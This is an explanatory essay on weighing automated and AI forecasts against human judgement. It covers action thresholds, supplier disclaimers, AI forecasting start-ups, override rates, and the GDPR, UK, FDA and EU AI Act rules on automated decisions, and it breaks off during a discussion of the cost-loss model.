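# Automated forecasts as advice and how to weigh them against human judgement

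## Forecasting tools and what they tell their users

A forecasting tool estimates something that nobody yet knows, such as whether a river will flood, how many coats a shop will sell in November, whether a patient will return to hospital or whether a government will fall. Many are statistical models that analysts fit to past records. A newer kind uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to search news and documents and produce a probability with written reasons. Doctors, judges, child-protection workers, retailers, farmers and traders consult these forecasts.

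Suppliers of forecasting tools often tell customers to treat the forecast as one input among several and not to act on it alone. They seldom explain this advice, perhaps because it sounds like common sense. To follow it, a customer has to know what the other inputs are and how far to let them move the decision away from the forecast. The customer also has to hope that departing from the forecast will do more good than harm.

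### Forecast, recommendation and decision

Suppose that on a Thursday a flood service tells two businesses on a riverside street that there is a 20% chance the river will flood the street by Sunday night. That message is a *forecast*, a stated probability or estimate of something not yet known. It contains no information about either business.

Two business owners can understand the same forecast and rightly act on it in different ways. Suppose a carpet warehouse and a café both face a 20% chance of flooding. The warehouse has £150,000 of stock at floor level, which a crew could carry upstairs for £5,000. Leaving it on the floor costs £30,000 on average, so the owner should call the crew. The café has a tiled floor, and a flood would cost it £4,000 in cleaning and ruined equipment. The only way to avoid that is to clear out and close for the weekend, which costs £2,000 in takings. Staying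 open costs £800 on average, so the café should stay open.

The warehouse and the café differ in their *action threshold*, the probability above which acting costs less on average than not acting. On these figures, the threshold is a little over 3% for the warehouse and 50% for the café, assuming the precaution prevents the whole loss.

A *recommendation* is a proposed action, such as "move your stock upstairs by Saturday". Whoever writes one has already made a forecast and a judgement about costs and aims, even if the reader sees neither. If the flood service sent that recommendation to the whole street, it would help the warehouse but lose the café a weekend's trade. The *decision* is what each owner then does. The line between forecast and recommendation is easy to miss. Somebody has to choose the level of risk at which a company's label turns red, and that choice depends on how harmful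 a missed warning is compared with a false one, even though the label looks like a plain forecast of trouble. An *advisory tool* is any system that supplies forecasts or recommendations to the person making the decision.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If the flood service is well calibrated, there will be a flood on about one in five of the weekends to which it gives a 20% chance. Whether it floods on any one weekend is therefore very weak evidence about whether the service is trustworthy.

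Walking to work on Friday, the café owner sees that contractors have taken down a stretch of the flood wall for repairs. The service's model uses rainfall and river levels and has no record of the wall, so what she has seen is *outside information*, a relevant fact that the user has and the model does not. If she closes the café because of it, she makes an *override*, a decision that departs from what the tool forecast or recommended. She has also *factored in* the forecast, because she used it together with something else that could change what she did. If she had instead decided in advance to close at 50% or above and otherwise open, and kept to that rule whatever she saw on the way to work, she would have been *acting directly* on the forecast, which means letting it alone determine what she does.

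### What suppliers ask of their customers

Suppliers of forecasting tools in quite different industries tell customers not to rely on the forecasts alone, but they agree much less about what else customers should consider.

The software company FlowForma sells FlowAssure, a platform that helps businesses check the companies they buy from. It summarises security policies and certificates and suggests a risk rating for each vendor. Under FlowAssure's *AI Disclosure Statement*, customers must review every output, validate the ratings and make the final choice to accept or reject a vendor. They may not treat the output as the "sole basis for material business decisions" or let it replace formal due diligence. Customers must therefore consider both the suggested rating and the findings of their own checks, but FlowForma gives no rule for what to do when the rating is "high risk" and the checks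 find nothing wrong.

In recruitment, ConveYour limits what its AI features may decide rather than how much their output should count as evidence. The features organise information about candidates and highlight relevant points for recruiters. This is not strictly forecasting, but the instructions are similar to those given for forecasting tools. The software must not act as the "sole decision-maker for a consequential employment action", and a qualified person must keep responsibility. ConveYour also tells users to check important information and to "override AI output when appropriate". The difficulty is knowing when an override is appropriate, and recruiters who can already judge that have little need for the advice.

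Of these suppliers, only Microsoft mentions weighing the output against human judgement. Its *Transparency note* for the machine-learning features of Business Central, its management software for small and midsized firms, covers forecasts of sales, cash flow, late shipments and departing customers. Microsoft warns that AI output cannot be perfectly accurate, that people who forget this may rely on it too much, and that having the output "weighted against human judgement and logic" can reduce the risk. It gives no number or method for the weighing. Imperfect accuracy is also an odd reason to give by itself, because human judgement is imperfect too, and users need some idea of which is worse and by how much. Microsoft also wrote the note for partner companies that build features on its software, so a shop manager who uses the sales forecast may never see it.

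Google directs users of its AI weather models to official agencies for forecasts and warnings. In June 2025, Google DeepMind and Google Research opened Weather Lab, a website that shows forecasts from these models, including 50 possible scenarios for a tropical cyclone up to 15 days ahead. In a standing notice at the foot of the site, reproduced in Geek News Central's *Google Is Working With With US National Hurricane Center To Test An* (2025), Google tells visitors who want official forecasts and warnings to "refer to your local meteorological agency or national weather service". Its terms for WeatherNext, the family of models behind the site, are stricter. Where life and property are at stake, users must "never rely on WeatherNext as a sole source of information" and must "always defer to official alerts".

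"Always defer" gives an official alert all the weight and the model none when they disagree about a danger to life. The rule does not help a farmer choosing a day to cut hay, who may have no alert to defer to. It also does not seem to be based on accuracy. Google DeepMind's *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025) reports that, in tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the company's model predicted storm positions five days ahead that were on average 140 km closer to the true position than those from ENS, the leading global physics-based system. This comparison between two models does not show that DeepMind's model is more accurate than an official warning, which human forecasters prepare from several models and from observations.

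Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center now see the AI model's live predictions and use them as one of their sources. A visitor who weighs Weather Lab against the Center's forecast may therefore be counting some of the same evidence twice. Google DeepMind plainly expects people to use the site to make decisions, and asks them to bear in mind that the models are still under development.

IBM, which sells planning software, advises readers of its page *What is forecasting?* to think of forecasting as a guide and "not the ultimate determinant for decisions". In its *Terms of Service*, SwarmOracle, a small AI prediction service, rules out financial and business decisions "based solely on" its predictions and directs customers to qualified professionals rather than to their own judgement. Noah Predict, which estimates political, maritime and kidnap risk, offers its output for "professional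 analytical consideration only" under its *Terms of Business*, and gives users source references, the model's rationale and indicators of confidence to consider.

In these documents, FlowForma, ConveYour and Microsoft give no figures comparing the tool's performance with that of a person in the customer's position. Without such figures, a customer cannot tell how far to depart from the output. All three warn against *over-reliance*, which means following advice that one should have rejected, but none mentions *under-reliance*, which means rejecting advice that one should have followed. The aim ought to be *appropriate reliance*, which means following advice when, and only when, it is better than one's own judgement. A customer who ignored every output would comply with all three documents and might still lose a good deal of money. Finding out whether such warnings change what people do would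 require evidence about users.

### The services that forecast politics, markets and regulation

Elections, wars and court rulings mostly lack the long numerical records that exist for weather and sales. Until recently, the best forecasts of these events came from people, especially superforecasters, a small group whose estimates have proved much more accurate than most. Several organisations now offer AI systems that forecast such events. These systems typically combine a large language model with a program that guides it through lengthy research, sometimes splitting the question among several copies of the model.

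Mantic is a London company that Toby Shevlane, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded with Ben Day in 2024. When it launched publicly in August 2025, with $4 million of early funding, it promised business and political leaders forecasts of supply-chain disruptions, geopolitical shocks and competitors' moves, according to Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025). In September 2026 it announced another $25 million. It adapts other laboratories' models, tests the resulting system on past events, grades the answers and adjusts the system. Mantic declines to name its customers, but in CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026), an investor on its board said that companies and government agencies were interested, that some already used the system, and that hedge funds and trading firms were especially eager.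 The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* adds that Mantic supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its sector and has worked for the British government.

FutureSearch sells forecasts to anyone with an account. The blogger Scott Alexander tried it in the summer of 2026 for his essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asking how likely the rate of common colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. It answered 7%, with an explanation and 212 sources, in five minutes and for $8. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. FutureSearch's co-founder, Dan Schwarz, also sees customers in medical research, who might want help choosing which treatments to fund.

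Preseen, a third start-up, gave 8.8% on the same question about colds. It was still in closed testing when Alexander wrote. One of its founders had used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events. Its other founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, said in La Gazette France's *L'IA qui prédit l'avenir, de quoi attirer la finance, les entreprises* that the company still prefers selling forecasts to running a fund because the market among decision-makers is worth far more than a fund could earn.

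For now the quickest buyers are hedge funds, and Veselovsky says this is because they move fast when they see money to be made. It probably also helps that traders can get their action threshold from a market price. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens costs 30 cents, the threshold is 30%, apart from fees and the risk of a bad run. The warehouse owner had to work out a threshold from a crew's quotation and a stock list, and a company deciding how to prepare for a new regulation has no such market price to use.

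In February 2026 RAND, an American think-tank, finished Integrated Strategic Forecasting (ISF), a system for policymakers. When The Economist asked about Iran for its article *AI models are being used to predict conflict*, ISF gave a 20% chance that the regime would collapse or give way to another by the end of the year, a higher figure than many experts would give. RAND ran the question without classified intelligence, and nobody vetted the inputs or outputs. Anthony Vassalo, its head of prediction technology, noted that such vetting is customary for forecasts that government agencies commission. That vetting makes human judgement part of the procedure before the forecast reaches the person who decides.

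After the autumn 2025 tournaments, Mantic's home page, *The world's most accurate AI predictions*, listed executives, traders, investors, researchers, strategists, risk teams and policymakers among its users and promised that they could "make decisions confidently under uncertainty". It said researchers could "complement traditional models" with its predictions, but gave no advice on how much weight a prediction should get. The page had seven worked examples, on questions from a Taiwanese recall vote to Revolut's banking licence. In all seven, the outcome favoured Mantic's forecast over that of the human crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Readers can see from the examples what the reasoning looks like, but they can't judge calibration from seven cases that the seller picked.

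FutureSearch's answer about colds, as Alexander reproduced it, ended with suggestions for further questions but gave no indication of how to weigh the 7% against the opinion of, say, a virologist. For RAND, the closest thing to guidance is *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, in which Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) propose that forecasting should complement and enhance intelligence analysts' established methods, not replace them. The paper is about forecasting in intelligence work generally and is not a manual for ISF.

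Some users have worked out their own rules. Yann Riviere, a human forecaster at Mantic, treats the firm's AI like another professional helping him to improve his predictions, the Hindustan Times article reports. Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, told The Economist that his team finds only three public conflict models useful, and only where fighting has already begun. He considers all models unreliable for predicting the outbreak of a new conflict. His rule ties the weight of a forecast to the kind of question, which most suppliers' terms do not do.

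In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who has worked with Preseen, argues that a bare probability is hard to use because people making decisions need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less so. He expects AI to help with this, because it can answer follow-up questions cheaply. If he is right, a customer who receives only "20%" has little basis for weighing it, however good the forecast. AI forecasts are now good enough for this to matter. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to humans and machines.

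### Two arguments for the instruction

The suppliers' documents partly explain two reasons why a customer should not simply follow a tool that forecasts better than the customer does. The reasons are easy to confuse because both leave the decision to a person.

The first may be called the accuracy argument. It has three premises:

1. The forecast leaves out things that the decision depends on.
2. The user knows relevant things that the model does not.
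3. The user can tell when these things matter and can weigh them about right.

Combining a forecast with human judgement gives better results than using the forecast alone, on average over many decisions. The improvement isn't guaranteed for any single decision, such as one about a weekend on the river.

Premise 1 is about the decision and would hold even if the forecast probability were perfectly accurate. The flood service's 20% leaves out the £5,000 for the crew, the value of the carpets and whatever else the owner cares about, such as whether he wants his staff carrying heavy rolls upstairs at midnight. Premise 2 is about the probability. The café owner's estimate of the risk could be better than the service's because she has seen the gap in the flood wall and the model has no data on it.

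Premise 3 is about skill. She has to recognise that the water would reach the missing stretch of wall. She also has to raise the 20% by roughly the right amount, rather than stopping at 22% out of timidity or jumping to 90% out of alarm, because her threshold is 50% and the size of the change determines whether she opens. On other mornings, when she notices something by the river that makes no difference, she has to leave the forecast as it is. ConveYour writes "when appropriate" and Microsoft writes "weighted", and both assume that the user has this skill.

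Alexander's essay illustrates premise 3 from a user's point of view. He asked two AI services for the probability of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, a cause to which his own movement had committed money and effort. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen 2.2%. He set both figures aside because he thought such an unusual, long-range event lay outside the kind of question on which these systems have a record. He added that this was "a bad look", since he was rejecting the forecasters the first time they seriously challenged his view of the world. His reason may be sound, but someone who simply disliked the answer would give the same one, and the accuracy argument depends on users being able to tell whether they have a sound reason or just dislike the forecast.

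The second argument is that an accountable person must make any decision that affects people entitled to ask for reasons and redress, however accurate the tool. Such people include a job candidate, a company that loses a contract, and a family told to leave home. A model cannot answer for a decision as a person can, by defending it, admitting a mistake, or losing a job over it. ConveYour's demand that a qualified person keep responsibility reflects this argument, as does FlowForma's clause making customers "solely responsible" for the final choice of vendor, though the clause also protects FlowForma. Google's deference to national weather services fits this argument better than the first, because those agencies have a public duty to issue warnings.

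Different findings would count against each argument. Suppose that records from the riverside street showed, over many years, that owners who departed from the flood service's figures lost more than owners who kept to them. This would count against premise 3, and so against the accuracy argument, but not against the accountability argument. The accountability argument requires that the owner decide, and she could do so while adopting the service's probability unchanged every weekend, as long as she had to explain to her staff and her insurer why the café was open when it flooded.

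## The difference between factoring a forecast in and acting on it directly

The café owner can accept the flood service's 20% forecast and still base her decision to open or close on how much a flood would cost her. Suppose she has just taken delivery of £8,000 of coffee machines, so that a flood would cost her £12,000 instead of £4,000. Staying open at a 20% risk now costs £2,400 on average, while clearing out and closing costs £2,000, so she should close. Her estimate of the risk is still 20%, but the machines have lowered her action threshold to about 17%.

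### What the two terms mean

Let *p* be the forecast and *x* everything else the user knows or cares about. A user acts directly on the forecast when, for any given *p*, the action is the same whatever *x* is. A user factors the forecast in when some change in *x* would change the action and some change in *p* would too. The condition on *p* excludes people who ignore the forecast. For the café owner, *x* includes the flood wall, which affects the probability, and the coffee machines, which affect the threshold.

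Both definitions concern what the user would have done in different circumstances, so a single decision can't show which one applies. A neighbour with an identical café might always keep to a cut-off of 50%. He and the owner would both open when the forecast is 20% and the wall is intact, and would act differently only when the wall comes down.

The difference is also a matter of degree. A user who would abandon the forecast only on seeing water come under the door is, strictly speaking, factoring it in. A more useful question is how many of the relevant facts that could realistically turn up would change what the user does.

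Someone who follows a fixed rule weighs other considerations only when choosing the rule. The neighbour thought about his costs when he chose 50%, and he has acted directly on the forecast every weekend since. That can be sensible for somebody who makes the same decision many times and seldom learns anything the model lacks. But an organisation can't show that it factors forecasts into individual cases by pointing to the meeting where somebody chose the cut-off.

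### Telling them apart in practice

The most direct way to tell whether a decision-maker factors a forecast in or acts on it directly is to compare cases with the same forecast but different facts and see whether the actions differ. A lender could take a hundred applications with the same predicted risk of default and check whether it treated applicants who had recently inherited money or lost a job differently from the rest. If nothing else in the file ever changed the decision, the lender is acting directly on the forecast, whatever its written policy. Differences in treatment are evidence of factoring the forecast in only if they follow facts relevant to the decision, because tired or prejudiced staff also treat applicants with equal scores differently.

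Another useful check is whether the user has the information, time and authority to depart from the forecast. If any of these is missing, the organisation is in effect acting on the forecast directly, though a user who has all three may still not use them. A reviewer who receives 400 flags in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, even if she takes no breaks. If her screen shows only a name and a score, she has nothing to weigh the score against. If her manager reverses every departure, her knowledge can't affect the outcome. She also needs to know something about the tool, because when she learns that an applicant has lost his job, she may count that fact twice unless she knows whether the score already reflects it.

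Another clue is whether the user reasoned about the case before seeing the forecast or only afterwards. Someone who sees "high risk" and then opens the file can usually find something in it to justify the label. A reviewer who writes down a view first at least leaves evidence of a separate judgement to combine with the forecast.

The difference depends on whether the user's reasoning could have led them to reject the forecast. Whether they reasoned before or after seeing it is only a clue. The café owner read the forecast on Thursday and noticed the missing wall on Friday, but her later reasoning still changed what she did. A doctor might record an estimate before seeing each forecast, then always replace it with the model's figure.

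### Why the override rate settles nothing by itself

Managers often have one number available, the share of outputs that staff override. Suppose review teams at two insurers each check 10,000 claims that software has flagged as probable fraud, and each team clears 100, an override rate of 1%.

At the first insurer, 100 of the flags were wrong, and the reviewers cleared exactly those, correcting every error of a very good model. At the second, 2,000 flags were wrong, and the reviewers approved nearly all the flags without real scrutiny. They cleared 100 claims more or less at random, about 20 honest and 80 fraudulent, which left some 1,980 honest customers under suspicion.

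The arithmetic shows why the rate can't separate them. Let *e* be the share of flags that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong flags that reviewers overturn, and *f* the share of correct flags that they overturn. Then:

override rate = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

For the first insurer this is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0, and for the second it is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.01. Both come to 1%, so the observed rate can't determine the three unknown ones. A high rate, such as 30%, is just as ambiguous, since it could come from alert reviewers correcting a poor model or from confident reviewers overriding a good model's correct flags. An insurer can tell these cases apart only by investigating a sample of claims, including claims its reviewers confirmed, to find out which flags were wrong.

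The rate is still worth watching over time. If it falls from 12% to 1% in a month when neither the model nor the claims changed, the cause is probably a change among the reviewers.

### Harder arrangements

A reviewer who confirms 99% of flags could therefore belong to either insurer. Her employer can find out which by mixing in, say, 50 claims that investigators have already cleared, with the evidence that cleared them in the file. If she clears 45 of these, her agreement with the other flags is some evidence that they are correct. If she clears none, she is probably not reading the files. Her employer should also look at how long she spends on each claim and what happens to her when she disagrees.

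With a ranked list, people can factor a forecast in for some cases and act on it directly for others. Suppose software ranks 200 job applicants by predicted performance and a recruiter carefully reads the top 100 applications. She may well factor the ranking in for those 100. The firm rejects the other 100 unread, so it acts directly on the ranking, and nothing in those applications can change the result. The cut-off may simply fall where the recruiter runs out of time, without anyone having chosen it. The firm would probably calculate her override rate from the applications she read, which leaves out the rejected half. Reading a few applications from the bottom of the list would help the firm discover mistakes, but the firm would still be acting directly on the ranking for every application left unread.

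Defaults are harder to classify. A hospital's software might book a follow-up call for every patient with a predicted readmission risk above 15%, unless the ward nurse cancels it with a written reason. The nurse can overrule the software, but if writing the reason takes her ten minutes and the call takes a colleague five, she will let many pointless calls go ahead. This is a weak case of factoring the forecast in, because facts about the patient can change the action only when she thinks they justify ten minutes' work. Requiring a reason can also prevent careless cancellations, so the extra work isn't always a defect. If the hospital required equally full reasons for confirming a booking, it would no longer be favouring the software's choice.

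A trading program can factor a forecast in, as defined here, without a person present. Suppose it receives a 40% forecast for an event. It buys a $1 contract on the event at 30 cents but not at 45, and it may also decline at 30 if it already holds too many similar contracts. The same forecast leads to different actions when other facts differ. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can use tools and take actions by itself, may also search for news that the forecasting model missed. If the program weighs those facts well, it could satisfy the accuracy argument for the suppliers' instruction, but not the accountability argument. People can still set the program's limits in advance and require approval for large trades, but they then judge the rules and the exceptions rather than each trade.

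In the last arrangement, a scoring firm sells its forecast to a customer firm. The scoring firm's contract says the decision is the customer's to make, and the customer then refuses every applicant below a certain score. The customer is acting directly on the forecast, whatever the contract says. Its staff can consider an applicant's circumstances but don't know which facts the score already takes into account. The scoring firm's staff know how the model works but don't consider those circumstances. European judges had to decide which of the two firms had made the decision.

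### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. On a quick reading, this seems to exempt any forecast that goes to a person for a decision.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, relied on much the same reading. It calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan and sends the result to lenders. After a lender turned down a woman whom the court papers call OQ, she asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

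In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the view that a credit agency such as SCHUFA only produces a score and the lender alone makes the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and its effects are legal or similarly significant. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The judges concluded that where a lender "draws strongly" on the score, giving it a determining role, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

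Their main reason was that the applicant could otherwise be left without an explanation of how the agency's model worked. If the lender alone decided, the agency would not have to give one. The lender would have to, but generally couldn't, because it doesn't have the information.

The German court's finding resembles an override rate and has the same weakness. A bank whose loan officers examined every low score carefully and nearly always agreed with it would produce the same pattern of refusals. The missing information makes the court's conclusion more persuasive, because an officer who can't learn what went into a score is badly placed to judge whether an applicant's circumstances should alter it. The judgment gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so a bank that departs from one low score in five can't tell whether its own reliance would count.

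Credit scoring can still be lawful when the score itself counts as a decision. Article 22 allows an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

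In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decision-making, after complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer reviews, and permanently deactivated those whose reviews stayed low. Uber has appealed. Biçer (2026), in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*, quotes the company as saying that it "fundamentally disagree[s]" and reports its claim that people now take part in these decisions. The tests above would have to establish whether those people could change an outcome.

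### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Since 5 February 2026, British law has defined more explicitly when a decision is based solely on automated processing. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, this is the case if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

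Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, as describing a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it informs people and lets them make representations, have a human intervene and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

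The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement, although ministers can settle particular cases by regulation. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft the ICO published in March, gives criteria close to the tests above. The reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, take the relevant facts into account, have discretion and authority to change the outcome, and review it before it takes effect. The reviewer should do this for every decision, not just a few. Designing the system, including choosing the cut-off, doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

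The ICO's criterion that the review take place at a point that will "ensure actual impact on the outcome" is awkwardly worded. Under a literal reading, a careful reviewer who agreed with an excellent model every time would fail, because her review changed nothing. An employer could also prove that its reviewers were involved by having them override the model at random. The criterion is better read as requiring that reviewers be able to change the outcome, which is what the ICO's other criteria concern.

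In an example from the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), a hospital system predicts how urgent each patient's condition is and sorts the patients accordingly. The ICO classes the prediction as profiling, and sorting patients by it without meaningful human involvement as automated decision-making. In *AI and Recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe calls software that screens CVs and ranks candidates "a textbook example" of automated decision-making. That seems right for applications nobody opens, but less obviously right for those a recruiter reads properly.

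Hogan Lovells, another law firm, stresses the difference between human involvement and human intervention. Involvement happens while the organisation is making the decision and can take that decision outside the automated-decision rules. Intervention comes afterwards, as a remedy for the person affected. A bank that lets customers ask for a human review of a refused loan has provided a safeguard, but its original refusal was still automated.

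The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Under that wording, a decision might not count as entirely automated if an official could reject it, even if they had no time to consider it.

Organisations have a reason to say that their staff are involved, because doing so frees them from the safeguards. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI Code of Practice on the Horizon* reports that the ICO found many employers who said they had human review in recruitment carried it out inconsistently or superficially. Applicants didn't know that software was in effect making some of the decisions.

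For public bodies, the older duty to make reasonable inquiries before deciding might cover part of what the safeguards miss. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) starts from a 1970s case about Tameside council, which wanted to keep its selective grammar schools. A minister ordered it to abolish them without finding out whether it could select pupils if teachers refused to help. The courts held that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to inform himself. Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should likewise inquire whether the system is suitable and reliable. This would give officials some of the information they need to weigh a forecast. The duty is a modest constraint, though, because judges step in only when no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient.

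From 10 December 2026, Australian organisations must describe in their privacy policies the computer programs that are substantially and directly related to significant decisions. Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026) explains that this can include a program that is a key factor in a decision made by a person. A nominal human reviewer therefore doesn't remove this disclosure duty, which is much lighter than the British safeguards.

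The British guidance may still change. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* described it as a draft in August 2026 and explained that courts would have to take the later statutory code into account. That code was still to come in November, according to TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026). The ICO has also been collecting evidence on AI agents. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO expects organisations to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately and to set approval thresholds in proportion to risk.

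### Medical software in the United States

American law bases this distinction on the software's design. Since 2016, software that gives recommendations to health professionals has been exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals from the body or from tests. It must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that the maker doesn't intend the professional to "rely primarily" on them.

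The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its current interpretation of the criteria, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, on 29 January 2026, replacing a version three weeks old. The guidance isn't binding, but the criteria are part of a statute. Software that fails them is still legal, but it remains a medical device, and the FDA can require evidence about it before it goes on sale.

According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the agency's document, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, if it meets the other criteria. The same software stays under FDA oversight if it predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours. A doctor with a day's warning has far less time to check the reasoning, and an error could do harm before anyone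 notices. The FDA also tolerates software that offers a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate, so a doctor doesn't need several options to exercise judgement.

This criterion concerns what the software enables and what its maker intends. A doctor who accepts every recommendation without reading it is acting on the output directly, but that doesn't by itself make the software a medical device. Under the SCHUFA ruling, by contrast, the status of a score depends on what its recipients do with it.

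### The AI Act's duties for suppliers and users

The EU's AI Act puts duties on both sides for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in recruitment, credit, education and public benefits. The flood service's forecast to a café and a shop's sales forecast would not normally be among them.

Article 13 requires suppliers to make a high-risk system clear enough that the organisations using it, which the Act calls deployers, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. A recruiter would therefore get some of the figures missing from the suppliers' general warnings, though the article doesn't require a comparison with human recruiters.

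Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and disregard, override or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also tell people when certain high-risk systems make or help make decisions about them. Critics doubt that overseers can do all that the Act expects.

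Under Article 6, a system on the high-risk list can be exempt from these duties if a person completes an assessment first and the system only checks it, and if the system isn't meant to replace or influence that assessment without proper human review. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so it excludes most forecasts about individuals.

None of these three articles applies to high-risk systems yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed their main start date of 2 August 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law.

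The four sets of rules make different demands of the person between the forecast and the action:

| Rule | What the person should know | Room to depart from the output | If this is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | No stated standard for the lender's staff | Judged by how strongly the lender draws on the score | Unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK test, with the ICO's draft guidance | The system's logic and limits, and the facts of the case | Authority to change the outcome before it takes effect | Usually lawful, with safeguards |
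| US criterion on independent review | The basis of the recommendation | Enough to avoid relying primarily on it | The software remains a medical device |
| AI Act Articles 13, 14 and 26 | The system's accuracy and limits, and how to read its output | Ability and authority to disregard, override or reverse it | A breach by the supplier or deployer, once the duties apply |

In Britain, human involvement can exempt an organisation from the safeguards for automated decisions, while under the AI Act it is an additional duty. A company that sells the same hiring software in London and Paris could therefore treat a recruiter's review as a way to avoid the British safeguards and as a requirement of the AI Act. Neither set of rules requires the company to show that the recruiter's changes improve hiring decisions.

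## Why a forecast does not settle a decision

Human review can improve on a forecast only if the forecast leaves something out. The accuracy argument's first premise is that every forecast does, however accurate its probability. The flood service's 20%, for example, doesn't include prices. Other forecasts also leave out what an action would achieve, which deals other people will accept once a company starts making offers, and how people will respond when they hear the forecast.

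### What it costs to act

The *cost-loss model*, a standard tool in weather forecasting, shows how prices enter a decision. Let *p* be the probability of a flood, *C* the cost of protection and *L* the loss that protection prevents. A firm that protects itself pays *C* whether or not the river rises. A firm that does nothing loses *L* if there is a flood, which comes to *pL* on average. Protection is therefore cheaper on average when *C* is less than *pL*, or:

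*p* > *C*/*L*

The ratio *C*/*L* is the action threshold. Suppose a printer on the riverside street has £80,000 of paper and machinery at risk and can hire a flood barrier for £10,000. Its threshold is £10,000/£80,000, or 12.5%. If the forecast chance of flooding is 20%, the printer should hire the barrier, because doing nothing would cost £16,000 on average. If the local supplier has run out and the next one charges £30,000, the threshold rises to 37.5%, and the printer should not hire the barrier on the same forecast. The decision depends on the barrier's price, which even a better forecast would not provide.

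The formula also shows when a more accurate forecast is worth paying for. With the £10,000 barrier, the printer should act at any probability above 12.5%, so it gains nothing from learning whether the true figure is 18% or 22%. A neighbour with a threshold of 19% would benefit from knowing, because it should act at 22% but not at 18%.

The model assumes, for simplicity, that protection always works. If the £10,000 barrier stops only half of floods, it prevents an average of £40,000 in losses per flood, so the threshold rises to 25% and the printer shouldn't hire it when the chance of flooding is 20%. The model also assumes that only the average cost matters. A firm that an £80,000 loss would bankrupt may sensibly act below its threshold, just as people buy insurance that costs more than they expect to claim.

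The model also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose the printer expects a better forecast on Friday, with a one-in-four chance that it will be 65% and a three-in-four chance that it will be 5%, which average 20%. If the printer waits, it will hire the barrier for £12,000 if the forecast is 65%, and run an average flood loss of £4,000 if it is 5%. The average cost of waiting is therefore £6,000. Hiring the barrier on Thursday costs £10,000, so the printer should wait, although Thursday's 20% is well above its threshold. It can work this out only if it knows when the next forecast is due and what the supplier charges at short notice.

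### Who is at risk and who can be helped

The half-effective barrier is a simple case of a wider problem. Let *p*₀ be the chance of a bad outcome without some action and *p*₁ the chance with it. The action is worth its cost when:

*p*₀ − *p*₁ > *C*/*L*

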